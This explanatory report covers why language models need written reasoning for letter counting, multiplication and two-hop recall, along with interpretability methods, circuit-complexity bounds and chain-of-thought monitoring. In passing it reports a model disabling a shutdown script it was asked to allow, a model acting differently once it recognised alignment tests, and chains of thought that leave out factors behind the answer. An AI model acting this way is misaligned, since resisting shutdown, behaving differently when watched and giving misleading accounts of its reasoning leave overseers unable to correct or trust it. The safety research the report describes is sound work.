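# Tasks that language models solve with chain-of-thought reasoning but not in a single forward pass

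## Single forward passes, chains of thought and the three tasks

Large language models (LLMs) are neural networks that generate text one small unit at a time. They fail at some simple tasks when they have to answer immediately but succeed when they first write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought (CoT). The usual examples are counting the letters in a word, multiplying two four-digit numbers and combining two remembered facts. Companies now train *reasoning models*, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before they answer, and many of these failures no longer appear in everyday use. But these models still have the same basic design, and failures of this kind return when an experimenter takes the written steps away.

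### One forward pass

A language model receives text as numbers rather than letters. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. According to *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026), that vocabulary usually has 50,000 to 200,000 entries. GPT-4's tokenizer cuts "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", as shown in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026). Capital letters, leading spaces and punctuation marks change the pieces, and the variants of "strawberry" in that paper's table use 22 different tokens.

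Each token number selects a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, to which the model adds information about the token's position in the text. The network then works only with these vectors, one per position, and passes them through a stack of layers that share one design but have their own learned weights. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) formally describes the transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current LLMs, as a function from a sequence of tokens to a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The transformer's depth is its number of layers, L. Current models have from a dozen to more than a hundred layers; Barolo gives 126 for the largest Llama 3.1 model.

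Every layer has two parts, *attention* and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP). Attention moves information between positions. For each position, the layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector. It takes the dot product of the query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, converts the results into weights, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the values. The vector at "berry" can therefore include information from the vector at "str", but not the reverse, because in a model that generates text a position has no access to later ones. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part adds its result to the existing vector. Every layer reads from and adds to this running sum, which researchers call the *residual stream*.

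After the last layer, an output matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score, or *logit*, for every token in the vocabulary, and a normalising function turns the scores into probabilities. This whole process is one *forward pass*, which yields the probabilities for one next token.

### Why a written token adds a step

To produce text, the program that runs the model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again on the longer sequence. The new token enters at the first layer like any other input, but its choice depended on the last layer's output. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper, points out that information can get from later layers back to earlier ones only through these tokens.

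Suppose an 80-layer model computes an intermediate result at layer 60, but the weights for the next operation are in layer 20. Layer 20 has already run, so it can't use the result in the same pass. If the model writes the result down, layer 20 can use it in the next pass.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same fact in terms of depth. A longer prompt makes the computation wider, because more positions run side by side, but a signal still travels at most L steps before the answer comes out. Writing T tokens means running T passes in sequence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each written token carries at most about 17 bits, while the vector that produced it contains thousands of numbers. So the model has to reduce its intermediate result to something a few tokens can hold.

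Extra tokens do not help in this way unless their content depends on the computation so far. If an experimenter appends a fixed string of filler to the question, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, the network has more positions to compute in, but no intermediate result is fed back into the first layer. The whole string can go through the network at once, and according to the analysis by He and colleagues, a model with filler in place of its chain of thought remains as shallow as a model with no chain of thought. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) credits filler tokens with adding computational depth, one additional pass per token, which seems to overstate their effect.

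### The three tasks

Even the largest language models used to answer that "strawberry" has two r's, when it has three. The tokens "str", "aw" and "berry" don't show their letters, so the model must have learned each token's spelling from other text. In a chain of thought, the model can first spell the word out as s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y. Each letter is then a separate token, and the model can keep a running count of the r's, reaching one at the third letter, two at the eighth and three at the ninth.

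In the multiplication task, the model must compute a product such as 3847 × 2916. A written solution can follow the school method, adding the partial products 3847 × 6 = 23,082, 3847 × 10 = 38,470, 3847 × 900 = 3,462,300 and 3847 × 2000 = 7,694,000 to get 11,217,852. A careful chain of thought also includes the single-digit multiplications and carries for each partial product.

Two-hop recall requires no calculation, only combining two facts that a model may have learned separately. Identifying "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*" requires the facts that John Lennon performed the song and that Yoko Ono was his wife. The question doesn't mention Lennon, and researchers call such an unstated middle item the *bridge entity*. Once the model has written "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon", his name is in the text and the model only has to recall who his wife was.

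*To CoT or Not to CoT?*, a meta-analysis of over 100 papers together with new tests of 14 models on 20 datasets, found that chain-of-thought reasoning gives strong gains mainly on mathematics and logic, and much smaller gains on other kinds of task. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, models were almost as accurate when they answered immediately as when they reasoned first, unless the question or the response contained an equals sign. Two-hop recall fits this pattern poorly, because it tests only knowledge, yet models need a written step to combine the two facts.

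### One token, several tokens, written steps

People who discuss these failures often run together three test conditions that give the network very different amounts of serial computation.

The strictest condition is a one-token answer, which the model produces in a single forward pass. Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) test letter counting this way in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*. Their prompts stop just before the count, as in "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is", and they take the most probable next token as the answer. The correct answers to their 10,000 prompts are split equally among 1, 2 and 3, so a model that always answers "1" scores one third. Two-hop questions usually come close to this condition too, since the first token of a name tends to identify the name.

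An eight-digit product is different because it normally takes several tokens, and therefore several passes, even if the model writes only the answer. Each answer token goes back in at the first layer, so earlier digits can help with later ones. How much they help depends on the order in which the model writes them. Suppose it writes the units digit of 3847 × 2916 first. It computes 7 × 6 = 42 and writes 2, with a carry of 4. The tens digit is then the last digit of 4 × 6 + 7 × 1 + 4 = 35. The answer digits are a poor chain of thought because the written "2" does not record the carry, so the network must compute the 4 again or fetch it from the vectors at earlier positions. If the model instead writes the leading digit first, as numbers are usually written, it needs carries from digits it has not yet written.

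In the third condition, written reasoning, the model generates text before its answer, and neither the content nor the length of that text is fixed in advance. The model can write down the carry, the letter or the bridge entity, and it can use more forward passes for larger problems.

Researchers usually call it the *no-CoT condition* when the model must answer without written steps, whether the answer is one token or several. A failure counts as one that CoT solves if the same model, with the same weights and no outside tools, answers new questions of the same kind reliably after writing steps but does much worse, perhaps no better than guessing, in the no-CoT condition. For multiplication, "not in a single forward pass" describes this gap only loosely, since the model takes several passes to produce even the failing answer.

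Under this definition, a task that one model fails may still be solvable by another network of the same depth. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) studies a transformer that learned multi-digit multiplication without writing steps through a special training method, while standard training failed. A model may also write steps it does not need. Korbak and colleagues distinguish the *necessity* of thinking out loud, where a model cannot do the task otherwise, from a *propensity* to do so. Only a test in the no-CoT condition can distinguish them.

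### Keeping the steps out

The no-CoT condition is easy to enforce for a one-token answer from an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download. The experimenter runs the network once and reads off the next-token probabilities, as Datta and colleagues do, so the model cannot generate hidden steps before answering. For longer answers, experimenters instruct the model to give only the result and show it a few solved examples in which the answer immediately follows the question.

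Commercial reasoning models are harder to control because some of them do not let users switch the reasoning off. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked around this problem in Google's Gemini 3 Pro by *prefilling* the reply, which means writing its opening words for the model so that the answer had to come next. Greenblatt also put 20 solved examples in the prompt and counted any response that came back with reasoning as wrong. The unusual format may lower the model's accuracy. There is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned and the company relaying its output did not pass the reasoning on, in which case the scores are too high.

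A memorised answer invalidates the test even when no steps are hidden. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may well have appeared together in the training text, or the model may guess a country that hosts often. They therefore exclude questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training. The *Imagine* question is a good illustration but would be a bad test item by that standard, because a great many texts mention both the song and Yoko Ono.

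Greenblatt guards against the same problem by building questions from unrelated facts, such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?", and by choosing templates with so many possible answers that guessing the most common one succeeds less than 5% of the time. Greenblatt also excludes phrases that amount to a name. For example, "the 17th US president" is used so often to introduce Andrew Johnson that a question about the 17th president's birthday is closer to one hop than to two. Researchers can also teach a model invented facts and then ask about combinations of them, but models combine such facts much less well than facts from their original training, so a failure on these questions may be weak evidence about how well models combine ordinary knowledge.

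Memorization is also a problem for letter counting. The question of how many r's are in "strawberry" is famous, so a correct answer to it alone is weak evidence that a model can count letters. Multiplication is the least affected of the three tasks, because there are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and very likely only a small fraction of their products appear in any training text.

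Tool calls are the remaining risk, since many AI products let the model run code or search the web. One line of code can count letters or multiply numbers of any length, and a search may find both facts needed for a two-hop question on one page. The model still writes the call and copies the result, but the network doesn't do the counting, multiplication or recall. A right answer from a chat product is therefore evidence about the network only if the tester has switched the tools off or checked that the model didn't use them.

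### How recent models do

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, September 2025) measured the gap with a task that resembles both recall and arithmetic. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. The model then receives a list of words and must return the sum of their numbers. Its score is the length of the longest list it can sum with at least 80% accuracy. Answering directly, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open-weight models of the time, fell below 80% with only two words. With written reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version of V3, reached 200 words, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432, and OpenAI's GPT-5 reached more than 1000.

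Sinha and colleagues also consider whether tools would remove the difficulty. They accept that tools shift execution from an unreliable model to a reliable program, but argue that some reasoning is too fuzzy to hand over to a program and that calling the right tools itself requires reliable execution.

Newer models have since replaced the ones behind the scores with written reasoning, and the no-CoT results have changed too. In Greenblatt's tests, both Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, gave the sum of uranium's atomic number and Euler's age at death without written steps in all 128 attempts. On a larger set of such two-fact sums, Opus 4.5 scored 64.7% when it saw each question once with no solved examples, and 85.7% with solved examples and the question repeated five times. The comparison with the earlier experiment is loose because the models had to recall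 these facts from memory instead of finding them in a dictionary in the prompt. Still, changing the prompt alone would have moved Opus 4.5 past an 80% threshold, which is a reason not to conclude from a single prompt format that a model cannot do a task without CoT.

There is less evidence on letter counting in recent models. In January 2026, Rabe and colleagues reported that many models had improved on the original strawberry question, but that recent models still got small variants of it wrong. They support this with examples, which do not give an error rate.

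### Three ways of looking inside

Accuracy shows that a model fails, but not where in the network. To locate the failure, researchers examine the vectors in the residual stream, mostly with three methods. Datta and colleagues apply all three to letter counting.

A *linear probe* is a classifier that takes the vector at one layer and position, multiplies it by a learned matrix and picks the category with the highest score. For letter counting, the categories are the possible counts. The experimenter trains the probe on words with known counts and tests it on new words. If it does well on the new words, the vector contains the count in a form that a very simple calculation can extract. A probe cannot show that the network uses this information.

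The *logit lens* needs no training. It takes the vector from a middle layer, normalises it and applies the output matrix that the model normally uses only after the last layer. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped at that layer. Repeating this at each layer shows where the right answer rises or falls in the ranking. The lens cannot show that information is absent, because a middle layer may hold it in a form that the output matrix does not convert into the right token.

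*Activation patching* intervenes in the computation. Datta and colleagues run a clean prompt, "The number of a's in apple is", and a corrupted one in which "ada" replaces "apple", and they store the internal vectors of the clean run. They then run the corrupted prompt again, but at one layer and position they put in the clean vector, and observe whether the output moves back towards the clean answer. Their measure is the logit of the clean prompt's correct answer minus the average logit of its two strongest rivals. The share that the patch restores is

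(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

If the measure is 2 in the clean run, −1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 after the patch, the patch has restored half of the difference. A negative share means that the patched component makes the correct answer less likely. Patching shows only that exchanging a vector changes the output on the prompts the experimenter chose, not what the vector represents.

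## Three views on what to study once written reasoning succeeds

The linear probe, the logit lens and activation patching are methods of *mechanistic interpretability*, the attempt to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal mechanisms. Each examines one forward pass over a fixed text, so they suit a model that has to give the number of r's in "strawberry" as its next token. A reasoning model may run several hundred passes before it gives the number, and then it is usually right. Researchers disagree about whether a single pass that fails at a task is still worth studying once written reasoning solves it.

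Most of their arguments come from a wider debate about interpretability, and few of the people making them were thinking about letter counting or multiplication. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six research orientations. The two that matter most for this disagreement are "ambitious" interpretability, which aims at a complete account of a network's mechanisms, and "pragmatic" interpretability, which chooses problems by their use for AI safety.

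### Study the written reasoning

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind argues that most mechanistic methods implicitly focus on single forward passes and do not generalise to reasoning models, even though most of the interesting behaviour of the strongest models involves reasoning. The team illustrates this with a model solving a maths problem. The model writes 50 sentences of a wrong approach, then "Wait", then five sentences of checking. It works through another approach in 40 sentences and states the correct answer. After 15 more sentences of checking, it states the answer again and then gives it to the user.

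If a researcher wants to know how the model found this answer, a method that analyses one pass and takes the earlier text as fixed gives no way to choose which pass to analyse. The pass that produced the final answer probably just copied it from the text above. The pass that first produced the answer may have combined the last two sentences of working, which could have been easy compared with choosing the second approach, spotting the mistake in the first one, or writing "Wait" at all.

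The team also estimates that a model with about 50 layers can do about 100 serial steps in one pass and about 100,000 in a chain of thought of 1000 tokens. Methods that trace an answer back through the layers assume that a later layer never affects an earlier one, which stops being true once the model writes tokens. The model also chooses each token partly at random, and methods based on gradients, which measure how a small change in one number would change another, do not work through a random choice.

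Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, therefore study the sentences of the chain of thought as its intermediate states. Because the model samples its tokens, one prompt can lead to many different chains. They argue that researchers should study this whole distribution by cutting a chain at some sentence and letting the model continue it many times. They describe moving part of a chain from one prompt to another as analogous to activation patching (activations are the network's internal vectors). In slides for a talk on this work, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2026), including Arthur Conmy, Neel Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan, write that "CoT is to a reasoning model as activations are to a forward pass".

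The comparison is better than it may look. In a standard transformer, the text so far and the weights together fix the probabilities for the next token. The vectors at earlier positions add no independent information, since the network would compute the same vectors again from the same text. They may still hold results that a reader could not find in the words, so the text can fix those probabilities without showing how the network computed them. Macar and colleagues accept this and distinguish whether the text affects the answer from whether it describes what happens inside the network. Their method addresses only the first question.

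Reading a model's chain of thought has already settled at least one practical case. Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, described it to the interviewer Robert Wiblin in July 2025. A model working through maths problems sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, even after it was asked to allow the shutdown. The team read its chain of thought, where the shutdown appeared as an obstacle to finishing the problems. When they added to the prompt that allowing the shutdown mattered more than the task, the resistance fell to zero. They ended the project there without examining any of the model's internal vectors.

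### Keep studying single passes

This report reconstructs the case for studying single passes. The nearest published defence is *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post by a researcher at OpenAI. It is about understanding networks in general and does not discuss these three tasks.

One argument is that every written token comes from a forward pass. To write "The performer of *Imagine* is John Lennon", the network has to recall Lennon in the pass that produces "John". To write a partial product, it has to get each digit right in some pass. So a chain of thought divides a task into pieces small enough for one pass, and what one pass can do determines how small the pieces must be.

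Another argument is that the failure shows what the written step supplies. Writing "John Lennon" puts the name into the text and sends it through the network again from the first layer. If the vectors in the failing run never contained Lennon, the step supplied the name. If Lennon appeared only after the layers that could recall his wife, the step supplied another pass through those layers. Comparing accuracy with and without the step cannot distinguish these cases, because writing the name fixes both problems. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) attributes failures on the second hop to the second kind of problem, a layer-wise mismatch between representation and reasoning.

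A diagnosis may also lead to a repair, as with the training method that let a transformer learn multi-digit multiplication without written steps. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* lists other cases in which a finding about mechanisms led to better models. One is the discovery of induction heads, attention components that continue a repeated pattern by copying what followed it before, which led to better state space models, an alternative to the transformer. These cases don't show how often such repairs happen. On two-hop recall, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tried two repairs based on plausible diagnoses, and both failed. If an intervention does what the researchers intended but the repair still fails, that is evidence against the diagnosis as a complete explanation.

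*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* adds two more general reasons. The first is that a programmer who looks for a fault by printing values learns a little from each attempt and may be misled, while a debugger shows many wrong assumptions at once. A chain of thought is arguably more like the printed values, although the post doesn't make that comparison. The second is that future systems will probably be very different from current ones, and people who know why a method works are more likely to predict when it will stop working.

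As evidence of progress, the post compares a circuit (a part of a network that carries out a particular behaviour) from 2022 with more recent ones. The 2022 circuit had over two dozen attention heads, while the recent ones explain behaviour of similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons. But the recent circuits come from small models that the researchers trained to be easy to interpret. One commenter objects that full human understanding is unattainable, because an AI system inherits much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of it. This objection is weaker against a narrow question, such as why a model fails to combine two facts it has learned.

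### Decide case by case

Most of the third view comes from Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The paper recommends that researchers start from a goal that matters for the safety of advanced AI, find a *proxy task* on current models that measures progress towards it, and try the simplest methods first. The team regrets its own work on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's vectors into components that people may be able to interpret. The team spent much of 2024 on these and measured progress mainly by how accurately the components reconstructed the vectors. The team says it learned far more by testing whether the method helped with particular tasks.

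The simple method to try first is sometimes a change to the model's internals rather than a reading of its text. Reading the chain of thought was enough in the shutdown case. But when Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Making the tests realistic enough to avoid recognition would have been very difficult. Anthropic's researchers instead subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's internal vectors, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. They found the direction by comparing the model's vectors on two prompts, and they understood only a small part of what was happening in the network.

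Applying this approach to the three tasks is again a reconstruction. A company that wants its chat product to count letters doesn't need to know the mechanism, since it can let the model spell the word out. A safety team that relies on reading chains of thought needs to know how much a model can do without them, and accuracy in the no-CoT condition measures much of that. An engineer who wants a network to multiply without writing needs to know why training failed, because the remedy depends on the kind of failure. If the network has computed the answer but doesn't output it, a small change to the network might be enough, but if the task needs more serial steps than the network has layers, no change to the training can help.

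Google DeepMind names computation in reasoning models as a promising area for exploratory work. It leaves out toy models and very small language models because their quirks may not generalise, and it asks researchers for a more convincing goal and proxy task before studying them. This higher standard would apply to a small transformer trained only to multiply.

Critics reply that nobody can judge in advance how useful basic research will be. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, an essay against Google DeepMind's position, grants that the position is appealing but calls it "quietly broken", and describes basic interpretability as a slow bet that should bring benefits nobody can specify beforehand. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* asks readers to imagine Newton or Darwin predicting how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. This objection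 is strongest when usefulness is defined narrowly, but DeepMind also accepts a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task, provided that understanding the phenomenon serves the larger goal. Researchers studying two-hop recall could predict, for instance, that running a model's middle layers twice would let it combine two facts that it now fails to combine.

### The argument against single-pass studies

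The strongest challenge to the second view has three premises. Supporters of studying written reasoning do not state it in this form, so it is reconstructed here from their case.

1. Researchers want to explain models as people use them.
2. In use, models succeed at these tasks by writing steps.
3. A mechanism found when the model may not write steps explains only what the model does under that restriction.

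If all three are true, studies of the no-CoT condition don't explain what researchers want to explain.

The best objection to the first premise is that people also need to know what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues ran their experiments for this reason. If models could not combine even two facts without writing, the more complex reasoning needed to cause serious harm would probably also have to appear in the text, where a monitor could read it. The no-CoT condition is the one that matters for judging whether such monitoring would work, even if users rarely see it.

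Balesni and colleagues' results made them doubt that two-hop questions are a good way to find out whether chain-of-thought monitoring is reliable. Models failed to combine two invented facts that they had learned separately, but could often combine an invented fact with one from their original training. Researchers could therefore wrongly conclude that models can't reason without writing if they tested only separately learned invented facts, or mistake memorised answers for reasoning if they tested only familiar ones. Balesni and colleagues write that researchers who want confidence in monitoring "might need to move beyond multihop question answering as a toy model of reasoning". They put this more firmly in the forum post that announced the paper, saying that researchers should move on. They suggest testing the monitoring itself, by giving agents realistic tasks while another model reads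 their chains of thought.

A reader replied in the forum discussion that basic findings still matter, especially when they show that language models learn from data differently from humans. One example was the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot answer when asked about B. The reader said this result had changed their views more than a direct study of monitoring had, and argued that there could still be other clean findings even though the two-hop results were messier. One author agreed that they might have over-corrected after unexpected results. Their doubt seems right about monitoring, which can be tested directly, but two-hop questions can still be used to study how a network stores and retrieves facts.

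The second premise is becoming less true of two-hop recall. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, Greenblatt reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop and 34% of three-hop questions correctly without written steps. In an informal test from September 2026, *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, one question required the model to identify the inventor that Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, answered correctly in all 20 attempts, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30% of attempts. When the question described Belgrade as the farthest-downstream national capital on the Danube, Astra fell to 70% and Sol to 0%. OpenAI's interface reported no reasoning tokens in any attempt. The test had only 24 prompts, but it suggests that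 the premise now holds only for longer chains of facts.

*Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) offers some support for the third premise. Most successful mechanistic explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, whereas the failures of AI agents build up over long runs, and the computation behind them may extend over many components, positions and time steps. However, a model uses the same weights whether or not it writes steps. After it has written "John Lennon", it still has to recall his wife in a single pass, probably much as it does when asked directly. A study of how the model recalls one fact could therefore carry over to written reasoning, but a study of why it fails to combine two facts may not, because a model that writes the bridge entity no longer has to combine them in one pass. So the premise seems too strong for recalling single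 facts and about right for the failure to combine them.

Even if we grant all three premises, the argument applies only to studies in which the model isn't allowed to write out steps. A researcher can also analyse a single pass in the middle of a chain of thought, such as the one that produced "Wait". Google DeepMind concedes that finding and studying the few passes that matter might work, but says that how to find them is an open research problem.

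### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement rests on four questions of fact. The value of diagnosing a failure depends on why the single pass fails. The network may lack the information, have it but not use it, or compute it too late for the layers that need it. Training may also have missed a solution that the same network could have learned. A different repair should work for each cause, so the two failed repairs by Balesni and colleagues show the risk of accepting a cause because it sounds plausible. If researchers can't identify the cause reliably, the case for the second view is much weaker.

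The first view depends on the written steps producing the answer. Researchers call a step *load-bearing* if removing or altering it changes the final answer. A model could instead reach its answer internally and write steps that don't affect it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites earlier research that found a model both following the written steps and solving the problem by a shortcut, with the two pathways merging in later layers. Nanda gave Wiblin an example of a chain of thought that omits an important factor. When models were asked whether magnesium or aluminium has the larger atomic number, and then asked again with the elements in reverse order, they sometimes gave inconsistent answers, each with a chain of thought that supported the answer but didn't mention the order.

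It is also unclear whether the mechanisms found in single passes reappear in written reasoning. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, a study with sparse autoencoders found that chain-of-thought prompts activate different sets of internal components from direct answers, which is evidence that the mechanisms do not simply carry over. But *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) describes inserting reasoning-related components from runs with a chain of thought into runs without one. That experiment would make little sense if the two conditions had nothing in common. Neither study shows whether a model looks up Lennon's wife in the same way in both conditions.

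Finally, Google DeepMind thinks the field will probably move from written reasoning to *latent reasoning*, in which a model carries out its intermediate steps in vectors, because vectors hold much more information than tokens. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* suggests that Astra's results may come from looping, or sending the vectors through the same layers more than once before writing a token. Macar and colleagues warn that the opportunity to interpret written reasoning "may close soon". If it does, researchers will have to look inside the network again. *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) argues that mechanistic study could show whether a model works through several steps or takes a shortcut. This would only partly support the second view, because current findings come mostly from networks that run each layer once per token. Google DeepMind also considers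 it highly unclear which of today's latent reasoning models resemble the ones that may eventually replace written reasoning.

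## Whether a single pass could do these tasks in principle

Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, a model of computation, to find tasks that need more serial steps than a network has layers. Their results don't rule out a single pass counting letters, multiplying or combining two facts at the problem sizes where language models have failed.

### Circuits of constant depth

A Boolean circuit consists of gates, each of which takes in bits and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Gates that don't depend on each other can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes when as much of it as possible runs in parallel.

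A circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists consider a family of circuits, one for each input length n, and ask how size and depth grow with n. *AC⁰* is the class of problems that a family can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates if the depth is the same for every n and the size grows no faster than a fixed power of n. A gate may have any number of inputs. *TC⁰* also allows majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count, and no AC⁰ family can compute majority.

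The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) places both classes at the bottom of a hierarchy. Above them are L, the problems a computer can solve with memory proportional to log n, and P, the problems it can solve in polynomial time. Theorists believe that P is much larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it.

A transformer resembles a constant-depth circuit because its number of layers doesn't grow with the prompt and each layer processes all positions at once.

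### Upper bounds for one pass

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with logarithmic precision can solve only problems in TC⁰ in one pass. Logarithmic precision means that the number of bits in each internal value grows in proportion to log n, where n is the length of the prompt. This is enough to store a position in the prompt but not the whole prompt. Their proof converts the network into a circuit layer by layer. An operation on one or two positions has so few input bits that a depth-three circuit with polynomially many gates can act as a lookup table for it. Attention must also add up n numbers, which majority gates can do in constant depth. A network with d layers becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2s)d, where s is the depth of the circuit that does the addition. Neither d nor s depends on n, so the total depth stays constant as the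 prompt grows.

Higher numerical precision doesn't avoid the bound. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (Chiang, 2024) extends it to levels of precision far beyond what is practical.

In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu, Zhou and Ma object to how such proofs treat rounding. The proofs assume that the computer adds many numbers exactly and rounds once at the end, but real hardware rounds after every addition, so the result depends on the order of the additions. Li and colleagues prove the TC⁰ bound with realistic rounding for fixed-point numbers, but leave open whether it holds for the floating-point numbers that models use.

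They also prove a stricter bound for *constant precision*, where the number of bits stays the same however long the prompt is. One pass of such a transformer can solve only problems in AC⁰, so on long enough inputs it cannot count or tell whether a count is odd or even.

Real models use 16-bit or 32-bit numbers, so their precision is literally constant. But 16 bits are enough to number 65,536 positions, so for prompts shorter than that, it is arguably a better approximation to assume that precision grows logarithmically with prompt length.

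### Counting and multiplying

Counting is in TC⁰ almost by definition. It is less obvious that multiplication is, because the school method passes carries from one digit to the next. In binary, each partial product is either zero or a shifted copy of the first number, so a circuit can produce all of them at once and then add them. Li and colleagues cite earlier proofs that both this kind of addition and multiplication itself are in TC⁰. When two binary numbers are added, a carry reaches a position if both digits are 1 at some lower position and at least one digit is 1 at every position in between. A circuit can check this for all positions in parallel, so it doesn't have to work out the carries one digit at a time.

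The logarithmic-precision bound therefore doesn't rule out either task. Li and colleagues also prove a converse, that constant-depth transformers with logarithmic precision can solve every problem in TC⁰ if the vectors may grow polynomially with n and each input length may have its own weights. So a transformer of fixed depth can compute any chosen binary digit of a product in one pass, given the right weights for that input length.

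The constant-precision bound excludes both tasks for growing inputs, since neither counting nor multiplication is in AC⁰. It doesn't exclude the small letter counts that occur in practice. An AC⁰ circuit can check whether a word of n letters has at least three r's by testing every set of three positions, and there are only about n³ such sets. This method fails when the count can grow without limit.

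Parity, the question of whether a string has an even number of ones, is in TC⁰, and Li and colleagues found that one layer was enough when they trained transformers on it. Pan and colleagues nevertheless list it among the inherently serial problems that a constant-depth transformer can't solve.

A language model has the further difficulty that it receives tokens instead of letters. Boman (2026), in *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, proves that this is no obstacle in principle. If the text of a word is its tokens' text joined end to end, then for any letter

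count in the word = sum of the counts in its tokens.

The proof is one line long. Each occurrence of the letter falls inside exactly one token, so the word's count is the sum of its tokens' counts. For the r's in "strawberry", "str" contributes 1, "aw" 0 and "berry" 2. Since the vocabulary is finite, a model could store every token's letter counts in a lookup table and add up the relevant entries. With 200,000 tokens and 26 letters, the table would hold about five million small numbers. Attention could do the adding by averaging over the word's tokens with equal weights, and the network could then multiply the average by the number of tokens. Boman reports no experiments and does not claim that trained models work this way.

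### Combining two facts

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou (2024), in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture*, prove a negative result about combining facts. The prompt lists who each person's mother is and what each mother's profession is, then asks for the profession of John's mother. A single attention layer has to produce the answer at the position of "John". With n entries in each list, it can't be right in every case if

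H(d + 1)p < n log n,

where H is the number of attention heads, d the length of each head's output vector, p the number of bits per number, and the logarithm is to base 2.

Their argument uses three imaginary people. Faye knows the list of professions, Grace knows the list of mothers, and Xavier has to name the profession of John's mother. Faye and Grace can send messages to Xavier but not to each other. Grace can tell him who John's mother is. Faye doesn't know which entry he needs, so she has to send her whole list, which takes n log n bits because there are nⁿ possible lists. If she sends fewer, at least two lists lead to the same message, and Xavier can't tell which profession is right where those lists differ.

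In an attention layer, the position of "John" plays Xavier's role. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors divided by the sum of the weights, and each sum splits into a part from Faye's tokens, a part from Grace's and the rest. In each head, Faye's tokens contribute d numbers to the weighted sum and one number to the sum of the weights. With p bits per number, that makes H(d + 1)p bits over all H heads, which is too few whenever the inequality holds.

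For a layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, the limit is 66,048 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 5,300 entries. On random lists of 10,000 entries, it guarantees an error rate of at least 17%.

Peng and colleagues suspect that deeper transformers have the same weakness, but they acknowledge that their proof does not extend to several layers. The first layer could bring the mother's name to the position of "John", and the second could then use it to search the list of professions. The theorem also concerns facts stated in the prompt, whereas in two-hop recall the facts are in the weights, and an MLP can look one up without receiving it through attention. The theorem is therefore weak evidence about why a model with dozens of layers fails to get from *Imagine* to Yoko Ono.

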